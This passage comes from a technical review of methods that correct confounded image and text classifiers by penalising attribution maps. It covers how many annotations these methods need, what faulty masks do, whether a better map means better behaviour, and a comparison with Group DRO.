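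Several studies avoid this problem by tuning on data in which they have broken the confound. Zhang and colleagues chose λ on validation images with changed tags. Friedrich and colleagues picked the value with the highest test accuracy on their two decoy datasets, and Dembinsky and colleagues also tuned on their test images. The results fairly compare the methods at their best, but they overstate what a user should expect. Friedrich and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they note that real datasets may offer no such test set.

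Working over a wide range of λ is a practical advantage that the accuracy tables don't show. On the decoy datasets, RRR was the most stable as λ varied. RBR, CDEP and HINT needed careful calibration, and training with them sometimes produced models that only guessed. RRR may lose this advantage on deep networks, since it did poorly on the knee data even when λ was tuned on data with changed tags.

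Shao and colleagues set λ without any unconfounded data. They matched the sizes of the prediction loss and the explanation loss, much as Ross and colleagues had recommended. This keeps either loss from dominating, but it doesn't show whether the network has stopped using the confound.

Masks on the validation images would allow a more direct check. One could replace the marked regions with random values, as Shao and colleagues did for their final test, and choose the λ that best preserves accuracy. Random values have the same drawback here as in CAIPI, so swapping the marked regions between images of different classes would be better where possible. But anyone who can make such images for validation can also make them for training, as counterexamples. Counterexamples came within two points of RRR in Friedrich and colleagues' comparison, and they don't require choosing a λ.

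## How many annotations are needed, and how accurate must they be?

Most of the experiments above used a correct mask for every training image. These masks are easy to produce for Decoy MNIST because the program that adds the squares can also record their positions. For medical images, a specialist may have to draw each mask, so a method that works with a few rough masks can be more useful than a slightly more accurate one that needs a correct mask for every image.

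Some methods replace the pixel mask with annotations that take less work to make. For each kind, the table lists a small amount that had an effect in at least one experiment, and what happened when the annotations were faulty or scarce.

| Annotation | Method | Small amount that had an effect | Faulty or scarce annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel mask on the confound | RRR | A few dozen masks (Decoy MNIST) | Masks over half the square worked almost as well on digits |
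| Pixel mask, used to alter the image | Counterexamples | Considerably more than RRR | Masks over half the square gave a third of the gain on digits |
| Bounding box around the object | Energy loss | 25 boxes (PASCAL VOC, attribution only) | Boxes enlarged by 50% made almost no difference |
| Highlighted words | Attribution losses on text | 16 sentences (film reviews) | Results varied widely between runs |
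| Word list | Attribution penalty on text | One list for 95,692 comments | The list also marks words that are valid evidence |
| Group label | P-ClArC | Eight images in the rarest group | The correction sometimes achieved little |
| Yes-or-no judgement | CFKD | 300 image pairs (follicles) | Random judgements reduced accuracy to chance |

These amounts come from different tasks, so we can't use them to rank the methods. A group label or a yes-or-no judgement is probably quicker to give than a mask, but no experiment here timed all three on the same data.

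### How many masks are enough

The number of masks RRR needs depends partly on how training uses them. On the 5-by-5 images with two possible rules, Ross and colleagues needed about 1,000 masks (5% of the data) to switch the network from one rule to the other. When every training batch included some images with masks, 50 masks (0.2%) were enough.

Each update of the weights uses a batch of 256 images. If 50 masks are scattered at random over about 20,000 images, roughly half of the batches contain no mask. For those batches, the explanation loss is zero, so the update depends only on the prediction loss, which favours the rule the annotator wants to remove. This probably explains most of the difference. Putting masked images in every batch requires no extra work from the annotator.

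Masks can also reduce the number of labelled examples needed. On these images, masking everything except the corners cut the number from almost 10,000 to fewer than 100. This mask makes the task much easier because only four of the 25 pixels remain. Masking everything except the three pixels of the other rule also helped.

Friedrich and colleagues tested random subsets of the training masks on Decoy MNIST and Decoy Fashion-MNIST. RRR needed masks for only a few dozen of the 60,000 images to overcome the confound, so the 1,000 masks in the earlier experiment are not a general minimum. With so few masks, most batches of 256 images would contain none.

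Counterexamples required considerably more annotations than masks did, probably in part because a large λ can strengthen the effect of each mask, whereas a counterexample normally counts as one more training image. The original images also stay in the training set, and in all of them the confound still predicts the label.

Ghitu and colleagues obtained worse results for RRR with few masks. They kept all the Decoy MNIST images and removed a growing share of the masks. Worst-group accuracy fell rapidly with RRR, but with Cert-R4, which penalises a bound on the gradient around each image, it hardly changed until no masks were left. They also reduced weight decay in proportion to the number of masks, which may explain part of RRR's decline, because RRR relies on weight decay to keep the network smooth between training points. Cert-R4 used no weight decay. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that masks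 on 20% of the training examples are enough for their method, and that mask quality matters more than the number of masks.

Small numbers of bounding boxes can also have an effect. Rao and colleagues trained a B-cos network on PASCAL VOC with boxes on 25 images, or 1% of the total. The share of positive attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3 points. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them. But with only 25 annotated images, the overlap between the box and the highlighted area improved by at most 1.4 points, and this improvement came with a 2.5-point drop in F1.

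These scores measure where the attribution falls, not whether the confound has been removed. In the Waterbirds-100 tests, which also used boxes on 1% of the images, the best worst-group accuracy was only slightly better than guessing.

### Which examples to annotate

More annotations don't always produce a better network. Joshi and colleagues varied the share of short film reviews that had rationales and measured accuracy on the long reviews, where the uncorrected network scored 89.8%.

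| Share of examples with rationales | Chosen at random | Chosen for low attribution scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| 15% | 86.2% | 95.3% |
| 50% | 89.8% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 95.5% | 95.5% |

The last column uses examples in which even the words that mattered most to the uncorrected network had low scores. This strategy did best overall on the unseen collections, and using 5% of the rationales worked slightly better than using all of them. Joshi and colleagues call this counterintuitive and don't fully explain it. Each figure comes from only three runs, so chance may account for some of the pattern.

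Annotating the examples on which the network was least confident, a common strategy in active learning, worked badly when many examples were annotated. With rationales for half of the examples, accuracy on the long reviews averaged 76.7%, well below the uncorrected network's, though it varied greatly between runs.

On a harder test, the artificial sentences that check specific abilities, the corrected network did better than the uncorrected one only when every training example had a rationale. A few rationales may therefore help with new sources of text without improving these abilities.

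### What annotation costs in time

Few studies measure how long annotation takes. Joshi and colleagues timed 178 online workers on 200 sentences from film reviews, with three workers per sentence. Highlighting the words that supported a given label took 110 seconds on average. Choosing a label took 141 seconds, and doing both took 263 seconds.

They then used the measured times to compare adding rationales with labelling more sentences for the same amount of time. Starting from 1,000 labelled sentences, they either highlighted rationales in some of these or added new labelled sentences. On the unseen collections of reviews, 30 minutes of highlighting (16 sentences) helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling (615 sentences).

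Highlighting looks extremely efficient here partly because the extra labels helped so little. The network already had 1,000 labels, and adding a few more slightly reduced its accuracy at first. Labels did better with more annotation time. On the test with edited film reviews, the network initially got every version right for 71.8% of reviews. After 48 hours of work, that share reached 73.4% with highlighting, 77.1% with new labels and 78.7% with new sentences that were both labelled and highlighted.

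These times cover only the marking. Discovering that the network uses a confound could take far longer for an unfamiliar dataset.

### Incomplete and arbitrary masks

Annotators miss parts of a confound and sometimes mark the wrong place. Friedrich and colleagues simulated both errors on the decoy datasets. The incomplete masks covered half of the relevant region, which is the square for most methods and the object for HINT. The arbitrary masks covered a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom edge, away from both the square and the object. The table gives the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, relative to no correction.

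| Method | Digits, correct | Digits, incomplete | Digits, arbitrary | Clothes, correct | Clothes, incomplete | Clothes, arbitrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +31.1 | +24.2 | +1.4 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +20.3 | +12.4 | +7.9 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +29.3 | +16.0 | −37.3 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +18.4 | +16.8 | +12.2 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.1 | +21.0 | −3.2 |
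| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +29.4 | +3.4 | −1.2 |

On the digits, incomplete masks worked almost as well as correct ones for RRR, RBR, CDEP and HINT. This is probably because the squares are a uniform grey and a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere. Training that weakens the response to one half of a square tends to weaken the response to the other half too. Incomplete masks might work less well on a confound made of different parts, such as a logo with text.

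With incomplete masks, RRR-G lost about half of its gain on the digits. Counterexamples lost two thirds of theirs on the digits and almost all of it on the clothes, because the unmarked half of the square stayed in the altered copies and the network could still use it to predict the class. Friedrich and colleagues are therefore too generous when they describe incomplete masks as nearly on par with correct ones for all methods.

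The arbitrary masks are a check on the methods. They contain no information about the confound, so they should neither help nor harm. RRR and counterexamples passed this check, since their small changes were within the variation between runs, but CDEP and RBR failed it.

CDEP gained 17.8 points on the digits with arbitrary masks, almost the same as with correct ones. This is a warning sign because the mask is the annotator's only way to tell the network what to ignore. If an arbitrary mask works about as well, the gain must come from some other effect of the penalty, such as a general restraint on what the network learns. That effect happened to favour the digits over the squares, but on other data it could favour the confound, and the annotator would have no way to correct it.

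On Iris-Cancer, only the mask determines whether the network should use the tumours or the flowers, so a method that ignores the mask's content would fail on one of the two tasks. A similar check of whether the annotations' content matters undermined HINT's results on visual question answering, where random importance scores worked as well as human ones.

On the clothing images, CDEP gained 12.2 points with arbitrary masks and 18.4 with correct ones, so the location of the mask may have made some difference. Friedrich and colleagues also tried empty masks, which mark nothing. With these, CDEP gained an average of 3.5 points on the digit images and 6.0 on the clothing images, but the standard deviations were larger than the gains.

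RBR had the opposite problem, losing 22.1 points on the digits and 37.3 on the clothes. The standard deviation on the digits was 39.6 points, which suggests that only some of the five runs collapsed. Two runs at the level of guessing would produce roughly this average and spread. The figures for the clothes fit four collapsed runs out of five. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse in training. Marking the wrong place could therefore make a network much worse than it was before the correction.

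### Boxes that are too large

A box drawn in a hurry often includes too much background. Rao and colleagues enlarged their training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50%. Results with the Energy loss stayed nearly the same, while results with the L1 loss got markedly worse. The L1 loss rewards attribution for filling the whole box, including the added background, while the Energy loss only requires the attribution to be somewhere inside the box.

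This tolerance has a limit. In the earlier four-pixel example, the Energy loss was −0.714 because some positive attribution fell on a person outside the bicycle's box. If the box also includes the person, the loss becomes −1, its best possible value, and training no longer discourages the network from using the person to recognise a bicycle. If a box is too small, the loss penalises attribution on parts of the object.

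### Masks from simple rules and clean data

A simple program can make the masks if the confound looks distinctive. Rieger and colleagues, for example, used a colour rule to mask the patches in the skin photographs. But the rule selects colours far from light skin, and Friedrich and colleagues note that the ISIC 2019 images show only Europeans with lighter skin. On darker skin, the rule could mark healthy skin or the lesion itself.

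Zhang and colleagues avoid the need for a rule by training a second network, the teacher, on a small set of images without the confound. The teacher then makes masks for the main training set:

1. Train the teacher on clean images, equal to 10% or 1% of the training data.
2. Compute the teacher's input gradients for each confounded image, and scale their sizes to lie between 0 and 1.
3. Mark every pixel whose value is below a threshold as irrelevant.
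4. Train the main network, the student, with TAP and these masks.

A teacher trained on data without the tags has not learned to use them, so its gradients at the tags should be small. The masks were far from exact, but they matched the tags better than random masks did. The 1% teacher's masks were almost as good as the 10% teacher's.

On the chest X-rays, 1% of the data is only about 50 images. Student networks trained with the resulting masks did well and were barely affected when the researchers swapped the tags. They also clearly outperformed their teachers, whose F-scores were 0.869 with 10% of the data and 0.668 with 1%. With random masks, two of the three students still relied on the tags.

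The knee X-rays were harder. DenseNet-121 kept good accuracy but was still somewhat sensitive to the tags, VGG-16 relied on them, and ResNet-18 did not train well. Raising the threshold marked more of each tag but also more of the useful parts of the image. It also made DenseNet-121 and VGG-16 rely more on the tags, so penalising a larger area does not make up for inaccurate masks. RRR and RBR seemed to work less well than TAP with the teacher's masks.

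This approach still requires someone to know which images are clean. That may be easy if one hospital never adds tags to its X-rays, but the approach cannot be used if every available image contains the confound.

### Masks from language prompts

Segmentation models can now outline an object from a short description or a single click. *CAMAL* (2026), which uses such outlines to correct where image networks focus, credits Meta's SAM 3 with making good outlines much easier to obtain.

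*MaskWAM* (2026), a robotics paper, reports measured times for annotating recorded episodes with masks of the objects that a robot had to handle. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL, identified the relevant objects from the robot's instruction, and SAM 3 outlined them and tracked them through the video. People checked the first round and found that 91% of episodes needed no correction. Annotating 50 episodes took about 3 minutes, or under 4 seconds each. If the instruction did not make clear which object was meant, a person clicked on it in the first frame, which added 5 to 10 seconds.

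These figures are for objects that are easy to name and see, so annotating a faint mark on an X-ray could take much longer. Still, they suggest that drawing the mask need no longer be the largest part of the work when a confound is a visible object.

In some methods, a program also chooses what to mark. *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein, 2026) used a language model to propose visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird. Grounded-SAM, a tool that finds and outlines whatever a phrase describes, then located these concepts in the training images. The method dropped concepts found in too few images of the class and combined the outlines of the rest into the mask. Training rewarded attribution inside the mask and penalised it outside.

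They fine-tuned vision transformers this way on 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes, without hand-drawn masks. The networks became more accurate on five benchmarks that include drawings, unusual viewpoints and difficult photographs. The concept masks improved robustness more than outlines of the whole object did. But these benchmarks measure general robustness, so they don't show whether the method removes a particular confound.

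The language model may even include a confound in the mask. Elisha and colleagues deliberately allow useful context, such as water, which can help identify a duck. But in Waterbirds-100 water is the confound, so a mask that included it would reward the network for the mistake the annotator wants to correct.

*From Attribution to Action* (2025) also cautions that segmentation models are usually not designed for the task and may highlight irrelevant regions. Its method, ALIGN, instead trains a mask-producing network jointly with the classifier, without human annotation. This adapts the masks to the task but could be risky on confounded data. If every horse photograph in the training set had a source tag, the labels alone would not train the mask network to leave the tag out.

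## Does a corrected attribution map mean a corrected model?

Attribution penalties are based on the idea that if an attribution map shows what a network relies on, lowering a confound's score in the map should make the network rely on it less. But the map may be unfaithful from the start, or it may become unfaithful during the correction. The second problem can arise because any weight change that lowers the explanation loss satisfies the penalty, even if it affects the map much more than the network's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to measure the map and the behaviour separately to find out whether the correction changed both.

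### How much attribution stays on the confound

Friedrich and colleagues measured the map with a wrong-reason score, the share of the confound's area that an attribution map highlights:

$$
\text{WR} = \frac{\sum_p M_p\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat A_p^{+} > \alpha\big]}{\sum_p M_p}
$$

The mask M is 1 on the confound and 0 elsewhere, and Â⁺ is the positive attribution, rescaled between 0 and 1. The threshold α is the average attribution over all the test maps. If 4 of the 16 pixels in a grey square have attribution above α, the score is 25%.

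They computed the score with three attribution methods, whichever one the network had trained with. These are the results for Decoy MNIST, where lower is better:

| Training | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| RBR | 2.0% | 15.2% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 15.0% | 27.8% | 37.9% |
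| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

RRR has the lowest score on input gradients and RRR-G has the lowest on Grad-CAM, because each method's training directly reduces the quantity that the score measures. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the explainer. RRR also lowered the other two scores, so the benefit partly carries over.

The RRR network still scored 32.1% on LIME, although its test accuracy was as high as if there had been no squares. Counterexamples, which don't penalise any attribution map, also left 36.9% on LIME. Much of the remaining score therefore probably comes from LIME itself rather than from the network using the squares. The comparison doesn't include scores for a network trained without squares, which would show whether this is right.

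The mismatch is even clearer for HINT, which uses Grad-CAM maps in training. It raised accuracy on the digits by almost 18 points, but its Grad-CAM score on the squares also rose, from 38.7% to 46.8%.

On the skin photographs, RRR-G cut the Grad-CAM score on the coloured patches from 35.2% to 0.9% and the LIME score from 63.6% to 34.7%, but accuracy stayed at 88.4%. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the methods are useful even where accuracy doesn't improve. The scores show that the maps improved, but not that the network stopped using the patches.

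### Why attribution methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, showed that eight common attribution methods all do the same kind of thing. Each one fits a simple linear model to the network around a given input and reports that model's weights. The methods differ in how they measure the fit and in which inputs they try to fit:

- Input gradients fit the network in a vanishingly small region around the image.
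- Integrated gradients fit it on faded copies of the image, from blank to full strength.
- LIME fits it on copies of the image with parts removed.

Han and colleagues proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem for the methods in this family, which doesn't include Grad-CAM. However well a linear model fits the network in one region, its error in some other region is at least as large as the distance between the network and the closest linear function. If the network is itself linear, that distance is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere, but this isn't possible for a strongly curved network.

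The theorem helps explain why penalizing one kind of attribution map may not correct another. RRR makes the network less sensitive to small changes in the training images, while LIME measures how the output changes when a whole region is removed. As with the patch whose effect levelled off, small changes to a region can have no effect on the output even when removing the region does.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion on how much a person learns about a function from an explanation at one point. Common explanations are uninformative without fairly strong assumptions about the function, but they become informative if the person can assume that the function is simple or robust.

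An attribution map can change completely while the network's output stays almost the same. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* by making barely visible changes to an image that turned its attribution map into a picture of their choice. In one example, the map showed the text "this explanation was manipulated". They traced this weakness to the geometry of the network's function and proposed ways to make maps more robust.

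A small formula shows how the same weakness could defeat a penalty. Suppose a confound x contributes 3x to the logit, and training changes this to

$$
z = 3x - 0.003\,\sin\big(1000(x-1)\big)
$$

At the training value x = 1, the slope is 3 − 3 = 0, so a penalty on the input gradient is zero there. But the added ripple never changes the logit by more than 0.003, so removing the confound still lowers the logit by about 3. Training is unlikely to find exactly this function, but the example shows that a network can satisfy the penalty with almost no change in behaviour.

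### Do better maps go with better generalisation?

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected networks that generalise well to also have attribution maps that highlight the right region, and tested this in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

Their first dataset was artificial. The network had to tell images with one cross from images with two, and a small box in a bottom corner also indicated the answer. In the test images, the box was in the opposite corner, so a network that relied on it would have an AUC of zero.

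The other two datasets contained real chest X-rays. In one, the task was to detect an enlarged heart, and the confound was the source of the X-ray, PadChest or the National Institutes of Health. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image. In the other, the task was to detect pneumonia, and the confound was whether the X-ray beam passed through the patient from front to back or back to front. The masks were boxes around the signs of pneumonia. In both datasets, the confound matched the disease in 90% of the training cases, and the researchers reversed the relationship for validation and testing.

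They compared ordinary training of a ResNet-18 with five ways of using the masks:

- RRR penalises input gradients outside the mask.
- GradMask also penalises gradients outside the mask, but takes them from the difference between the two class scores.
- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask and trains only on the shuffled images.
- ActDiff shows the network both versions of each image and penalises differences between its internal representations of them.
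- Adversarial training uses a second network that tries to tell the two representations apart, and trains the main network to make this impossible.

A map's score is the overlap (IoU) between the mask's pixels and the same number of the map's highest-scoring pixels. The table gives averages over ten networks, and the overlap is for input-gradient maps.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
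|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

On the artificial images, networks with better maps generalised better, but this relationship disappeared on the X-rays. For the heart task, masked training gave the highest AUC with slightly worse maps than no correction. For pneumonia, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while the overlap fell slightly. GradMask had the best pneumonia maps, but its AUC was no better than guessing. That was still an improvement on 0.20, which means that the confound had made the network's predictions worse than chance. The GradMask network may have stopped using the direction of the beam without learning much about pneumonia.

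A better map also barely improved classification when there was no confound to remove. When each disease was equally common in both sources, GradMask raised the overlap for the heart task from 0.48 to 0.55, but the AUC only from 0.93 to 0.94. ActDiff reduced the AUC to 0.63.

These results are strong evidence against using a plausible map as a sign of good generalisation. Whether the maps were faithful is less clear, because a mask only marks where the valid evidence is, and a confound can lie there too. The direction of the beam, for example, may change how the lungs look. Attribution can then move into the mask while the network still uses the confound. Viviano and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods is guaranteed to remove a confound inside the mask, and caution that they tested only small medical datasets with large differences between training and test data.

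### Measuring behaviour and explanations separately

Dembinsky and colleagues designed their 2026 study to separate these possibilities. They cut out objects from Fashion-MNIST, resized and rotated them, and placed them at random positions on small colour photographs from CIFAR-10. They then added a confound, which was either a patch, a matching background or a tint. Each version had 20,000 training images. Because they had built the images themselves, they knew which pixels belonged to the object and could show a network the object or the confound alone.

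They trained a ResNet-18 from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, using four objectives from VisFIS. Two of these penalise or reward attributions, and the other two train the network on altered images. For each objective, they chose the penalty strength that gave the highest accuracy on images with random confounds, then examined the same networks in three other ways.

One was a direct measure of reliance, which they call foreground preference:

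$$
\Phi = A_{\text{object only}} - A_{\text{confound only}}
$$

Each A is the network's accuracy when given only that part of the image, with the rest replaced by a uniform fill. A network that scores 50% on objects alone and 90% on confounds alone has a preference of −40 points. If training lowers the confound accuracy to 70% and leaves the object accuracy unchanged, the preference improves to −20 points, but the network is no better at recognising clothes. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore report both accuracies as well as the difference.

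To measure plausibility, they computed the share of attribution that fell on the object, using six attribution methods. To measure faithfulness, they removed pixels step by step and checked whether the network still predicted the same class. If a map is faithful, removing the highest-scoring pixels first should change the prediction early, and removing the lowest-scoring pixels first should change it late. Their score combines the two:

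$$
\text{score} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\,(S_k - F_k), \qquad w_k = \Big(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\Big)^3
$$

S and F are each 1 if the prediction is unchanged after step k and 0 otherwise. Pixels are removed from lowest score to highest for S, and from highest to lowest for F. The weight w is larger for early steps. With 20 steps, the tenth counts about 17% as much as the first.

The table summarises the results for ResNet-18. The figures are the largest average gains, in percentage points.

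| Objective | Accuracy with random confounds | Reliance on the object | Plausibility | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalise or reward attributions | At most +1.6 | Small, inconsistent gains | Up to +14 | Rose in some cases, mainly for gradient-based maps |
| Train on the object alone | Up to +4.8 | Clearest gains, for patches and backgrounds | Modest gains | Often fell |
| Be unsure without the object | Rarely improved | Unclear, as both accuracies often fell | No consistent gain | No clear pattern |

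The objectives that most improved the maps were not the ones that most improved behaviour. Plausibility also improved more for the three gradient-based attribution methods than for LIME and two other methods that test the network by removing parts of the image. The wrong-reason scores showed the same pattern, which arises because the training penalised input gradients.

Faithfulness did not improve along with accuracy or plausibility. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, training on the object alone improved both accuracy and reliance, but faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. When the patch matched the class equally often, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training shifted the map towards the object more than it shifted the network's behaviour,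 so the map understated how much the network still used the patch.

A faithful map isn't evidence of a good model either. An uncorrected network that relies on the patch can have a highly faithful map because the map highlights the patch.

Dembinsky and colleagues interpret the results through Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Agreement with a human mask may be evidence of good reasoning in an ordinary network, but it is much weaker evidence in a network trained to produce that agreement.

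The study used only artificial confounds and only one attribution method in training, input gradients. Selecting the penalty strength for plausibility or reliance instead of accuracy could also change which objective looked best.

The penalties may also have been too weak. The researchers tried values of λ up to 1, although the penalty on attribution outside the object was sometimes a hundred times smaller than the prediction loss. They thought this range was enough because the maps changed at small values of λ and then levelled off. But their results show that maps don't reliably reflect the network's behaviour, so a larger λ might still have changed what the network used.

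### Does plausibility help when the map is faithful?

Ying and colleagues argued in 2022 that an explanation's plausibility matters only if the explanation is also faithful. They examined 4 million predictions by networks that answered questions about computer-generated scenes. Among predictions with the most faithful explanations, about 90% of those with the most plausible explanations were correct, compared with about 12.5% of those with the least plausible. When explanations were unfaithful, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy.

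This supports part of the premise behind RRR. If a map accurately shows what the network used, and the network used the right objects, the answer is usually right. But this correlation is across individual predictions, so it doesn't show that training a network to produce more plausible maps improves its answers. When Ying and colleagues compared whole networks, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

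VisFIS gave the highest accuracy on questions whose common answers had changed, but its explanations agreed less with the human ones than the uncorrected network's did. The rank correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.23. Rewarding only agreement raised the correlation to 0.37 but improved accuracy less.

They also tested whether direct measures of good reasoning, such as accuracy on the important objects alone and stability when unimportant objects changed, could predict a network's accuracy on the changed questions. Ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on the changed questions. Combining it with the reasoning measures gave 0.852, so the measures did not improve the prediction. A network can therefore score well on several measures of reasoning without being more likely to perform well on new data.

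### Penalties that did change behaviour

Correcting the attribution map sometimes improves the model's behaviour too. RRR restored accuracy on Decoy MNIST in several studies, and in tests by Ghitu and colleagues it raised worst-group accuracy on that dataset from 22.4% to 85.4%. They argue that penalties fail when the gradient varies too much around each image, because its value at one point is then a poor guide to the network's behaviour nearby.

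To test this, they computed a bound on how much the gradient in the marked region could vary. On a set of skin images with planted squares, the average bound was about 6,700 without correction, 5,800 with RRR and 1.3 with Cert-R4, their method that penalizes the gradient around each image. Worst-group accuracy was 48.4%, 68.3% and 78.1%, respectively. These results fit the idea that explanations are informative about robust functions, but the results on the ISIC photographs fit it less well. Rand-R4 had the best worst-group accuracy there, yet its bound was larger than the uncorrected network's (1.4 against 0.42).

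The choice of attribution map can also determine whether a penalty works. ISNet, the method in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* (Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli, 2024), uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through the layers to divide a class score among the parts of the input. ISNet penalises any relevance on the background, whether it counts for or against the class.

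In one experiment, each training image had a circle, square or triangle in the background that indicated its class. The networks were then tested on images where the shape still matched the class and on images where it indicated the wrong class. A network that ignores the shapes should get the same F1 score on both.

| Training | Dogs: matching | Dogs: misleading | X-rays: matching | X-rays: misleading | Faces: matching | Faces: misleading |
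|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.926 | 0.071 | 0.775 | 0.195 | 0.974 | 0.398 |
| Grad-CAM (GAIN) | 0.935 | 0.100 | 0.410 | 0.219 | 0.886 | 0.633 |
| RRR | 0.851 | 0.299 | 0.464 | 0.426 | 0.794 | 0.557 |
| Gradient times input | 0.550 | 0.545 | 0.542 | 0.417 | 0.496 | 0.503 |
| LRP (ISNet) | 0.548 | 0.548 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.807 | 0.807 |

Without correction, the network identified 192 of the 201 test dogs when the shapes matched and 10 when they were misleading. ISNet's score didn't change on any of the three datasets. On the dogs and faces, it was close to the 0.556 and 0.802 that an ordinary network scored when trained without shapes, so ISNet had not made the network insensitive to everything. Gradient times input does seem to have done that on the faces, where its score was stable but low.

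ISNet's developers ran this comparison themselves, and the planted shapes lay entirely in the background, where the penalty applies. But ISNet also generalised better than the other networks on COVID-19 and tuberculosis X-rays that had no planted shapes and came from sources outside the training data. So a penalty on attributions can correct a model's behaviour under favourable conditions, and RRR's failures don't show that every such penalty fails.

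### Masks based on physics

Another reply to the negative results is that the masks marked the wrong regions. People usually mark the object, but the evidence a network should use may not match the object's outline. Dembinsky and colleagues accept that penalizing or rewarding attributions can help if the mask reflects what causes the label. As an example, they cite a study of metal fatigue by Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025), *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*.

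The task was to find the tip of a crack from measurements of how the metal's surface had moved. Stress should be high around the tip, so Talies and colleagues calculated the stress field for each sample and rewarded the network for matching its attribution map to that field. One version of the target marked all high-stress areas equally, and another grew weaker as the stress fell. As a control, they trained networks to highlight irrelevant corners of the image.

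They trained ten networks with each target. Reliability is the share of samples from a differently shaped test piece in which the network marked exactly one connected region as the crack tip. The deletion score measures faithfulness by removing the highest-scoring parts of the input first.

| Target for the map | Validation loss (lower is better) | Reliability | Deletion score, before and after (lower is better) |
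|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, on or off | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No target | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

The maps became more faithful with the physical targets and less faithful with the misleading ones. The on-or-off stress field gave the best reliability, but the graded stress field gave the worst, with large differences between networks. Basing a target on physics therefore didn't guarantee better results on new data. Reliability is a limited measure, because a network can mark a single region in the wrong place.

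Training with the misleading targets moved the maps towards irrelevant corners, yet the networks found crack tips about as well as those trained without a target. Talies and colleagues think this is because every target drew attribution away from the noisy measurements along the crack itself. The result also shows that a network can do its task with a badly misplaced map.

Few other tasks come with a theory that predicts where the evidence should be. Talies and colleagues acknowledge that suitable cases are hard to find, partly because most expert knowledge can't be turned into a target map unless someone draws the map by hand.

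## Do these methods beat those that use no explanations?

Group labels make it possible to correct a network without attribution maps. If some images break the usual link between the confound and the label, training can give those images more influence. Group DRO and Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) are two well-established methods that do this. A method based on explanations should at least match them to justify the extra work.

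### Group DRO: training on the worst group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group of images has little influence on it. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$
\min_\theta \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)
$$

Each group g is a combination of class and confound, such as waterbirds on land, and n_g is the number of training images in it. In practice, the algorithm trains on all groups at once and gives more weight to those that have had a high loss.

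The two-feature model that illustrated RRR shows how group DRO differs from ordinary training. Suppose 98 of 100 "yes" examples are (1, 1) and the other two, where the confound is reversed, are (1, −1). The confounded weights (1, 3) have a cross-entropy of 0.018 on the first group and 2.13 on the second, or 0.060 on average. The correct weights (4, 0) have 0.018 on both. Weight decay of 0.01 times the sum of squared weights adds 0.10 for the confounded weights and 0.16 for the correct ones. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss plus weight decay, which is lower for the confounded weights (0.160 against 0.178). Group DRO replaces the average with the loss on the worst group, which makes the total lower for the correct weights (0.178 against 2.23).

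This objective can fail when a large network memorises its training images, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, using photographs of celebrities in which gender was a confound for hair colour. With ordinary settings, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without Group DRO. When they stopped training early, it rose to 88.3% with Group DRO but fell to 25.0% without it. When a network can't fit every image, ordinary training sacrifices accuracy on the rare groups.

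### DFR: retraining the last layer

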